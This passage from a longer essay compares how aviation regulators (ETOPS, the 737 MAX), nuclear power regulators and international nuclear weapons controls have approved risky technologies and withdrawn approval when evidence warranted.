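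Regulators had approved Concorde with far less relevant experience than they had for other jets. Downer thinks they should have refused, and probably would have if the British and French governments had not invested so much in it. He notes that Concorde mounted its engines in shared housings, which the rules forbid on other jetliners, and that this contributed to the accident. After the crash, regulators withdrew its certificate, and the fleet stayed on the ground for more than a year while engineers modified the aircraft. Regulators could reverse their decision, but the fleet was too small for them to have learned of the danger earlier from its flights.

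### How far from an airport

A twin-engine aircraft must be able to reach an airport on one engine. In 1953 American regulators limited twin-engine airliners to routes within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at their speed with one engine stopped. The limit was sensible because piston engines failed often. It also kept twins off the most direct ocean routes, which airlines flew with three- or four-engine aircraft.

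Jet engines proved much more reliable, and in 1985 the FAA began to let some airlines fly certain twin-engine jets up to 120 minutes from an airport. It extended the limit to 180 minutes in 1988. The rules are called ETOPS, for extended-range twin-engine operations. Each approval applied to a particular airline and a particular combination of airframe and engine. To qualify for 120 minutes, an engine type could have no more than about 0.05 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 hours worldwide. For 180 minutes the limit was 0.02. An airline normally needed a year of experience with the aircraft before it could fly at 120 minutes, and another year at that limit before it could go to 180.

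At the limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, an engine has a 1 in 50,000 chance of stopping in any given hour. If one engine stops three hours from land, the other has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of stopping before the aircraft arrives. The first failure is itself unlikely, so a double failure should be extremely rare.

Like all redundancy calculations, that one assumes that failures are independent, and people who wrote the rules knew it. In 1983 an Eastern Air Lines jet lost oil from all three engines over the sea because mechanics had left off the oil seals. The crew reached Miami on the one engine they had managed to restart. Under ETOPS, airlines generally may not let the same mechanic do the same job on both engines during one maintenance visit. This rule does not cover every cause that can disable both engines. In 2008 ice in the fuel system starved both engines of a British Airways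 777 seconds before it landed at Heathrow. The plane came down short of the runway, and everyone survived. Engineers then redesigned the part where the ice had collected.

The 777 was also an exception to the usual sequence. In 1995 the FAA let it fly up to 180 minutes from an airport as soon as it entered service, because Boeing had designed it for the purpose and had run an unusually long test programme. Regulators accepted those tests in place of a service record for the model. They had ten years of experience with other twin-engine aircraft on long routes, which fits Downer's account fairly well, but the fuel ice was the sort of rare condition that he says tests will miss.

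In 2000 the FAA first let a twin-engine airliner fly more than 180 minutes from a diversion airport, when it approved the 777 for 207 minutes on North Pacific routes. In 2007 it changed the rules to allow longer limits, and it later approved the 787 for 330 minutes. In 2018 airlines found cracks in the compressor blades of some Rolls-Royce engines on the 787. Engineers feared that if one engine stopped, hours of extra thrust might break the blades in the other. The FAA cut the limit for the affected aircraft from 330 minutes to 140 until Rolls-Royce had replaced the blades. Airlines kept flying, but they had to change some routes and use other aircraft.

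This rule is aviation's closest match to the idea of gradual, revocable permission. Regulators extended the limit as the engines proved reliable, and when one type of engine developed a fault they reduced it for that type alone. They could do this because single engine shutdowns are common enough to count and almost never hurt anyone, so regulators can use them as a warning of a much rarer disaster. Many technologies have no such harmless early failure, and their regulators would have less evidence to go on however patiently they proceeded.

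### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 in the 1960s. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing 737 MAX* (2024) notes that the company has kept modifying it since. In 2011 Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft, but Airbus was already selling a version of its A320 with more efficient engines, so Boeing decided to fit new engines to the 737.

The 737 sits low on the ground, so the larger engines had to go further forward on the wings. The University of Michigan case study *Boeing 737 Max* explains that this sometimes made the nose pitch up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose back down. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far as first planned. MCAS used one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing left MCAS out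 of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement, and told airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training.

Boeing had a strong reason to call the change minor, because it could then amend the existing certificate under a process that was more relaxed for technology the FAA had already approved, and airlines could save on training. Boeing employees, acting for the FAA, approved much of the work, and some of the FAA staff who decided on pilot training did not know how powerful MCAS had become. The US House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld information and that the FAA had failed to supervise the company.

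On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A sensor had given false readings, and MCAS had pushed the nose down 24 times, according to Long's case study of the accidents. Within days Boeing and the FAA knew that a bad sensor could cause this, and they told airlines to remind pilots how to switch off the automatic control of the tail. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a repair the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for a similar reason, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the total deaths to 346.

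China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after. The United States followed on 13 March, and the FAA lifted its grounding order about 20 months later, on 18 November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once each time it detects a problem, and to leave the pilots enough control to override it. The FAA also required simulator training.

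The second crash is harder to excuse. After the first, the FAA had clear evidence of the fault, the authority to ground the aircraft and its own estimate of the danger, but it chose to keep the MAX flying for more than four months. Learning about the fault quickly did not protect the people on the Ethiopian flight, because the regulator judged the risk acceptable while the repair was being made.

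Once the FAA did act, it could reverse its approval completely. The grounding cost Boeing billions of dollars, but airlines leased or kept other aircraft and most passengers still travelled. According to Boeing's figures, the MAX had two fatal crashes in about 7.4 million flights up to the end of 2025, or 0.27 per million, compared with 0.08 for the previous version of the 737. Both crashes happened before the grounding, and most of the flights came after it. This suggests the repair worked, though the MAX still has a short record compared with the older aircraft.

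The MAX also shows a weakness in using design stability to guide regulation. A rule that makes small changes easier to approve gives manufacturers an incentive to make big changes look small. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, points out that no regulator can perfectly define a light modification. The aviation journalist Learmount, in *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis*, writes that everyone in the industry knows Boeing should have designed a new aircraft. A new aircraft would have had less service experience, but regulators would have examined it as a new design. The 737's long record contained no evidence about MCAS, which had never flown on a 737 airliner before the MAX.

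Downer attributes the two crashes to design faults that Boeing could have avoided, rather than seeing them as an unavoidable part of learning. He sees the same carelessness in a later accident. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX above Oregon because workers had left out the bolts that should have held it. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded similar aircraft for about three weeks and limited Boeing's rate of production. Downer warns against concluding too much from a few events, but he suspects that managers at Boeing had become less willing to pay for precautions whose value they could not easily show.

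Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that aviation's practices transfer poorly to other technologies, including nuclear reactors. They can also weaken within aviation, since no law can fully specify the judgements they depend on. If they do weaken, the effect will show up slowly in the accident record, because each neglected precaution matters only in rare conditions. An airliner can fly for years before those conditions occur, and by then the factory may have built hundreds more.

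## Nuclear power and growth ahead of experience

The first full-scale civilian power reactor in the United States started up at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957 and could generate about 60 megawatts. By 1966 utilities were ordering reactors of around 1,000 megawatts, although none of that size ran until 1973. Regulators therefore had to approve large reactors on the basis of calculations, small experiments and the record of much smaller ones, whereas aviation regulators could judge a new airliner by the record of similar aircraft. Nuclear power has still killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal has, which makes it harder to draw a simple lesson about haste from this case.

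### Orders that outran the record

In 1963 General Electric offered to build a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. According to a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the company expected to lose money but hoped to create a market. Its rival Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars. But utilities bought 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. The manufacturers promised that bigger plants would produce cheaper power, so designs grew from 500 megawatts to 800 and then 1,000, while operating experience was limited to plants of up to about 200 megawatts. Engineers had used this "design by extrapolation" on coal-fired plants since the early 1950s, and it had seemed to work.

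Oyster Creek began operating in 1969. By then the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. This was the problem of long lead times that Collingridge described. The regulators were also overstretched, because their caseload grew by about 600% between 1965 and 1970 while their staff grew by only about 50%.

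A reactor's size matters because radioactive fragments in the fuel keep decaying and producing heat after the reactor shuts down. Fifteen minutes after shutdown, this decay heat is about 2% of the reactor's full heat output. A 1,000-megawatt plant produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, since it turns only about a third into electricity. Its decay heat at that point is about 60 megawatts, as much as Shippingport's full electrical output, and enough to melt the fuel if it isn't cooled.

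### From containing accidents to preventing them

The AEC had begun cautiously. As Morone and Woodhouse recount, in 1947 it set up a committee of outside scientists, chaired by the physicist Edward Teller, who wanted reactors kept far from people. The committee ruled that a test reactor about a tenth the size of those common in the 1980s was too large to build near Chicago, and the AEC moved it to the Idaho desert. Scientists at a laboratory near Schenectady, New York, wanted their reactor close by, so they proposed to enclose it in a gas-tight steel sphere, which was the origin of the containment building.

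Neither distance nor containment could protect the crew of a nuclear submarine, so the navy's engineers tried to prevent accidents altogether, with wide safety margins, duplicate systems and strict training. By the late 1950s the AEC required commercial reactors to have both containment and measures to prevent accidents. It checked each containment design against the "maximum credible accident", the worst sequence of failures that experts considered possible. Regulators assumed that people would make mistakes in building and running a reactor, and tried to ensure that the reactor would tolerate those mistakes.

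Larger reactors undermined this approach. Manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion to the reactors. In 1966 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the successor to Teller's committee, warned that a molten core might burn through the floor. An AEC task force concluded in 1967 that containment could fail if the emergency cooling failed. The AEC considered putting a water-cooled steel tray under the reactor to catch the melted fuel, but no such device could deal with every kind of failure. The AEC kept approving large reactors and relied mainly on preventing meltdowns.

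Morone and Woodhouse explain that regulation became much harder once regulators had to prevent the worst accident instead of relying on a containment building to hold it. They did not need to know what would cause an accident that the building could hold, but to prevent one they had to anticipate every cause, and engineers could always think of another. For a single broken pipe, they had to estimate how hot each part of the core would get, how violently steam would escape and how fast replacement water should arrive. Some of these quantities were almost impossible to calculate without melting a real core.

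The available experiments raised doubts about emergency cooling. In 1970 and 1971 researchers in Idaho tested it on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core, which nobody had predicted. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result did not prove that the cooling would fail in one. The AEC tried to keep the result from the public and from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It had also been diverting money from a larger cooling experiment to the breeder reactor, a design meant to make more fuel than it used.

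The AEC had put development first in an earlier case. In 1956 its safety advisers said they knew too little to be confident in the safety of a breeder reactor planned within 30 miles of Detroit, but the commissioners granted a conditional construction permit anyway. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though very little radioactivity escaped. Congress voted in 1974 to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation, and the NRC took over regulation in January 1975.

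### Two studies of a disaster that had not happened

In 1957 the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740, estimated that a major reactor accident could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in damage. The estimate assumed that a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, or about 165 of electricity, released much of its radioactive material. WASH-740 called such an accident extremely unlikely, but *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) notes that the odds came from a poll of experts. When researchers repeated the study in 1964–65 for the larger reactors then on order, the worst case rose to 45,000 deaths, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The AEC did not publish the update at the time.

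The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400, set out to calculate the odds of a serious reactor accident. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led the work, which took three years and cost about $4 million. His team started with an event such as a broken pipe and traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. To estimate how often a system would fail, they worked backwards from its failure to the pumps, valves and operators that could cause it. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and emergency cooling fails once in every 100 breaks, that sequence will melt a core once in 100,000 reactor-years. The total risk is the sum over all sequences.

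The team estimated a total rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years and predicted that most melts would kill nobody. For 100 reactors, it estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that killed 1,000 people, about the same as the chance of a meteor hitting an American town.

The operating record was too short to test these figures. Commercial reactors of this kind had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. Even if the true rate had been one in 1,000 reactor-years, twenty times the study's estimate, the chance of seeing no melt in that time would have been 82%.

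In 1977 the NRC asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The panel praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". It could not tell whether the odds were too high or too low, but it found that the stated margins of error were much too narrow. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

WASH-1400 shifted official emphasis from the consequences of a nuclear disaster to its probability, and the effects on emergency planning were soon obvious. Downer blames the study for ending official work on consequences, because regulators concluded from it that a disaster was too improbable to plan for. That goes too far, since WASH-1400 did estimate consequences, including a worst case of 3,300 early deaths.

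### Three Mile Island and the industry's inspectors

On 28 March 1979 maintenance workers at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from a 906-megawatt reactor. The reactor had been in commercial service for only three months. It shut down as designed, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure. The valve then stuck open, but the control panel showed it as shut. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. It took them more than two hours to find the mistake, and by the time they flooded the core about half of it had melted.

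The containment held, and fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor escaped. Two decades of studies found no rise in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. About 144,000 people left the area, many after confused warnings that a hydrogen bubble might explode.

Before the Three Mile Island accident, regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe. They had paid much less attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes, although WASH-1400 had identified both as major causes of meltdowns. A short article by the NRC's historian, which shares the study's title, *The Reactor Safety Study*, describes how the accident revived support for the study's method two months after the commission had disowned the study's summary. Engineers have since used the method mainly to find weak points in a plant, which depends less on an accurate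 estimate of total risk.

The industry had also missed a warning. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage, but nobody made sure that crews at other plants learned of it. Airlines had failed to share a warning in much the same way before the 1974 crash near Washington. After Three Mile Island, the NRC set up an office to study operating data, stationed at least two inspectors at every site and required more training on simulators. It also required an evacuation plan for everyone within ten miles of a plant.

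The utilities founded their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. Teams that include staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years and grade it. Chief executives see one another's grades, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. In his 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that the utilities policed one another because one company's accident could close everybody's plants.

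Performance then improved greatly. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to well under one by 2000. American reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 88% in 2000 and more than 90% in most years since. Not all of the improvement can be credited to INPO, because the NRC tightened its rules over the same years. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, also linked a 10% rise in operating performance to the sale of plants to companies that competed to sell power.

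Inspections still missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold the pressure. The NRC had let the company postpone this inspection by several weeks.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 26 April 1986 operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, switched off safety systems for a test and lost control of the reactor. The reactor's design made their errors far more dangerous. Its power rose when its cooling water boiled, and its control rods had graphite tips that could briefly increase the power as the rods went in. The emergency shutdown button inserted the rods, so pressing it may have caused the final surge. Engineers had seen the rods' effect at a Lithuanian plant in 1983, but the designers had not corrected it or properly warned the operators.

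The explosion at Chernobyl blew the top off the reactor, which had no Western-style containment building. Bodansky (2004) counts 31 plant workers and firefighters who died within about two months. The World Health Organization estimated in 2006 that the radiation might eventually kill up to 9,000 people in Belarus, Ukraine and Russia. Soviet officials and their successors moved more than 300,000 people from their homes. Iodine levels around Three Mile Island, in the United States, were three times as high after Chernobyl as they had been after that plant's own accident.

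Engineers altered the fuel and control rods in the remaining reactors of this type, and in 1989 operators around the world founded an international counterpart to INPO. The accident changed less in the United States, where the industry correctly said its reactors could not fail in the same way. Ukraine kept other reactors at Chernobyl running until 2000 because it needed the electricity.

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan began on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake cut off outside power and a tsunami about 14 metres high hit a plant prepared for less than 6. The water flooded most of the backup generators, many of them in basements, and three reactors melted down. A single cause had disabled the backups, as with the 747 that flew into volcanic ash. The plant's operator had calculated in 2008 that a wave could exceed 15 metres, and had asked for more research before building better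 defences.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, about 150,000 people left the area. The prefecture attributes more than 2,300 deaths, many of them of elderly people, to the strain of evacuation. The government has attributed one cancer death to radiation. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, which had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. American regulators ordered plants to keep portable pumps and generators ready for a long loss of power.

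Japan also closed all its reactors for safety checks. They had supplied nearly a third of the country's electricity, so Japan bought large amounts of gas, coal and oil instead. By the end of 2025 it had restarted only 14 reactors. Governments can reverse a decision to use nuclear power, but doing so costs much more than grounding one type of aircraft.

### Too few reactors, and too many kinds

Downer argues that regulators cannot know how safe reactors are in the way they know how safe jetliners are. The world had about 400 working reactors before Fukushima. He calculates that even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined operating hours would be only about a tenth of what statisticians would need to confirm the reliability that regulators demand.

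Reactors also differ from one another far more than airliners do. Some use ordinary water under pressure, some let it boil, and others use heavy water or gas. Each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt each plant to local earthquake and flood risks, so a lesson from one reactor may be of little use at another. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, many experts assured the public that the accidents had little relevance to other designs. Downer replies that, if so, those reactors' years without accidents are also little evidence that other plants are safe.

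The obvious remedy is to standardise reactor designs, as France did. It built 34 reactors of about 900 megawatts to closely related designs, then 20 of about 1,300 megawatts. Lessons from one reactor applied more readily to others, but a fault could also appear in many plants at once. In late 2021 engineers found cracks in the emergency cooling pipes of one reactor and then in others. Inspections, repairs and delayed maintenance kept many reactors shut, and French nuclear output in 2022 was the lowest for more than thirty years.

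Enough meltdowns have happened to estimate roughly how often they occur. Downer quotes a range of one serious meltdown per 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, depending partly on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. At those rates, 400 reactors would average one serious meltdown about every three to nine years.

| Assumed rate | Expected interval with 400 reactors |
|---|---|
| One per 1,300 reactor-years | 3.25 years |
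| One per 3,600 reactor-years | 9 years |
| One per 20,000 reactor-years (WASH-1400) | 50 years |

These rates are averages over the whole history of nuclear power and may overstate the risk from today's plants. In the fifteen years after Fukushima, the world's reactors ran for about 6,000 reactor-years without another serious meltdown. If the rate were one per 1,300 reactor-years, the chance of this would be about 1%, so that rate is probably too high for the present fleet. At one per 3,600, the chance would be about 19%, so the record since Fukushima doesn't rule out that rate. Reactors may have become much safer since 2011, but fifteen years is too short a period to show that they are as safe as WASH-1400 claimed.

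### Deaths per unit of electricity

A nuclear meltdown does not necessarily kill many people, because containment and evacuation can protect them. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research website, compared deaths from accidents and air pollution across energy sources in *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
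| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure includes about 2,300 deaths from the Fukushima evacuation but only a few hundred from Chernobyl. If Chernobyl eventually kills 9,000 people, the rate rises to a little over 0.1, still about 200 times lower than coal's. The comparison leaves out abandoned towns and contaminated land, and the estimates for coal depend on how dirty the plants are and how many people live downwind. Even so, no plausible correction would close the gap. Coal's harm is continuous, so it gets less public attention than an explosion.

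### The cost of caution

If nuclear power saves lives by replacing coal, then slowing it down can lead to more deaths. American reactors became much harder to build. Morone and Woodhouse cite government studies that put the labour for a 1,000-megawatt plant due in the early 1970s at 3.5 million hours. For plants due in the mid-1980s, the forecast was 13 to 18 million hours. Part of the increase came from regulators, who kept looking for new causes of accidents and repeatedly ordered changes to half-built plants. Later safety features, such as devices to catch melted fuel and shells to resist aircraft, also made new designs larger and more complex, according to Regulation (2025), a Cato Institute magazine.

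Regulation was only one cause of the slump. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, so the collapse began before Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and interest rates rose. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. It also found that safety rules only partly explained why containment buildings had more than doubled in cost.

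In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that fossil fuels would otherwise have generated the same electricity, and multiplied that output by the death rates for coal and gas. Sovacool and colleagues replied that the comparison ignored renewable energy and efficiency. That is a good objection to the paper's forecasts but a weak one to its estimate for the past, since wind and solar power were very expensive for most of those years.

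Reactors had been getting cheaper until the late 1960s. Lang (2017) calculated in *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* that if this trend had continued, nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths by 2015. This bolder claim is much less convincing because it extends an early trend for nearly fifty years, and General Electric and Westinghouse were losing money at some of the early prices.

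Better evidence comes from reactors that governments closed. After Fukushima, Germany shut eight at once and decided to phase out the rest, closing the last in 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) used hourly data from power stations to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. It found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and it estimated the cost of the phase-out at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. An earlier version of the paper estimated about 1,100 such deaths a year. Supporters of the phase-out answer that it helped Germany build wind and solar power faster, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

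In Japan, some of the harm came from higher electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that people used less electricity as prices rose, and that more of them died in cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014.

These studies make a strong case against closing sound reactors while coal plants are still running. They do not settle what the AEC should have done in 1966, when it could have limited new reactors to about 500 megawatts until a few of that size had run. That would have meant burning more coal in the 1970s, but it might have avoided some of the redesigns that later made nuclear plants expensive.

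### Faster licensing since 2025

The American Action Forum, a think tank, counts only two reactors in the United States that began operating under the licensing process dating from 1989. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and required it to decide on each application for a new reactor within 18 months. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the commissioners. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* points out that no president had dismissed a commissioner before. The NRC was created to separate safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power, but its commissioners now have more reason to worry about displeasing a president who wants reactors built quickly.

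In March 2026 the NRC finished licensing rules for reactors of any type, so companies with unusual designs no longer need exemptions from rules written for water-cooled ones. Congress had asked for these rules in 2019, well before Trump's order. Nuclear Engineering International reports that officials expect them to cut reviews to 18 months or less. In April the NRC loosened the requirements for licensing hearings. In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul that Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, calls possibly the agency's most consequential in a generation.

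Many of the companies hoping to benefit want to build small reactors, some producing only a few megawatts. Small reactors have less decay heat to remove, and their owners would lose less if a design failed. This is close to what Collingridge recommended. But the designs vary widely, using gas, molten salt or liquid metal as the coolant, and most would start with very little operating experience.

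An NRC rule of October 2026 could help with that because it lets companies support an application with test results from demonstration reactors run for the Energy Department or the military. Applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Utilities skipped the step of building a demonstration first in the 1960s, though it will be useful only if the commercial reactor closely resembles the one tested.

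In November the NRC also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will focus on significant safety issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. The danger its members recognised in 1966 came from bigger versions of a familiar design. The committee could still take up such a problem under the new rule, but only if someone first recognised that it was significant.

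## Nuclear weapons and control without slowness

Governments did not introduce nuclear weapons gradually, and none has found a way to reverse their introduction. Yet nobody has used one in war since August 1945, and only nine countries have them. Fear of retaliation explains part of this restraint, but it doesn't explain why so few countries have built the weapons or why none has gone off by accident. Those results owe more to scarce materials, inspections and strict limits on who can fire a weapon, and perhaps to luck.

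### Three weeks from test to use

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, date the start of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, to October 1941. The army took over in 1942, and about three years later, on 16 July 1945, scientists tested a plutonium device in New Mexico. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium and a simpler design, which engineers trusted so much that they did not run a full test before the attack.

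In November 1952 the United States exploded its first hydrogen device, which was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The two superpowers together had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

Governments have cut the world's total of nuclear weapons from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and South Africa dismantled all six of its bombs around 1990. But the knowledge of how to make them remains, so a country that disarms has to trust that its rivals will not rearm. This is an extreme case of the competition that Collingridge thought made technologies hard to change.

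### The plan to give the bomb to the United Nations

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee to work out how the world might control atomic energy. His deputy, Dean Acheson, chaired the committee and led the work with David Lilienthal, who had run a federal power agency. Consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of the report, which the committee finished in March.

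The consultants thought inspections alone would fail, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, and inspectors would have to work out what each country intended to do with its plants. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. A country would break the rules just by running such a plant itself, so inspectors would not have to prove what the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that none would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

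One part of the scheme depended on a technical mistake. The authority would supply countries with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed would be very hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists criticised the idea within weeks, and it has never worked.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal at the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and changed it substantially. He presented the plan in June 1946, and a few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a rival one.

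| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | UN ownership | Private industry, under UN licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Handover at the end of a phased transition | Handover at the end, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destruction within three months |
| Punishment for cheating | No automatic penalty | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each country's own courts, with the veto kept |

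The two governments could not agree on the order of the steps. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium and its laboratories first, while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its uranium reserves and of its progress in atomic research, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. These disclosures would also have given American bombers a list of targets. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

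Baruch spent much of his effort trying to abolish the veto, which Acheson and others thought hardly mattered. If a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission. In December 1946 ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan faced too many obstacles for better diplomacy to have saved it. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and American generals wanted to keep theirs to offset the much larger Soviet army. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium, but it tested a bomb in August 1949. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have left the Soviet Union exposed to attack. This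 obstacle seems the most important, because it would have remained even if more trusting leaders had replaced Stalin.

Zaidi and Dafoe are more surprised that the idea got as far as it did. A government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history formally offered to give it up. They infer that a shock can win serious support for radical proposals, but that much of the support will be brief or cynical. They also caution that this is a single case and that the American side is much better documented. AI governance researchers mostly treat the plan's failure as a warning, according to the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

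Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, famous as a pacifist, urged the United States to threaten war. Truman had practical reasons to refuse. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners did not know where most of the Soviet atomic plants were.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and scarce material

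In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a much weaker body than Oppenheimer had wanted, which inspects nuclear plants but does not own them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, gave the agency a larger job. The treaty lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, but requires them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises to accept IAEA inspections and never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, then announced in 2003 that it was leaving, which the treaty allows on three months' notice.

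Inspections are workable because a bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel with 3% to 5%, but weapon designers want about 90%. To raise the share, engineers turn the uranium into a gas and spin it through thousands of centrifuges. To get plutonium, they need a reactor and a heavily shielded chemical plant. A group that knows how a bomb works still cannot build one without one of these materials, so fissile material is a chokepoint. An appendix to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, lists significant enrichment plants in only 14 countries, and a few of those plants may be idle.

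IAEA inspectors work much like auditors. A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors weigh the material, take samples, seal containers and install cameras, then compare the results with the declaration. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a first bomb. For highly enriched uranium, that is 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

Separative work units measure the work of enriching uranium. Enriching natural uranium to 90% takes a little over 5,000 units for each significant quantity, roughly the amount needed for one bomb. In early 2025, Iran's plant at Natanz could do between 48,000 and 60,000 units a year, enough for about ten bombs. Nearly all of the work goes into the early stages, because they remove most of the unwanted uranium. A country with a stock of uranium enriched to 60% has therefore done most of the enrichment work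 needed for a bomb's core.

This accounting works well for material that inspectors know about, but it can miss secret plants. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large weapons programme while they regularly checked its declared material. The IAEA then wrote an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites, but countries can decline to sign it. Centrifuge plants are small enough to hide. Iran built one inside a mountain near Qom, and Western governments exposed it in 2009. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had worried about this kind of plant, which a country may legally own and can use for peaceful or military purposes.

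### Kennedy's forecast

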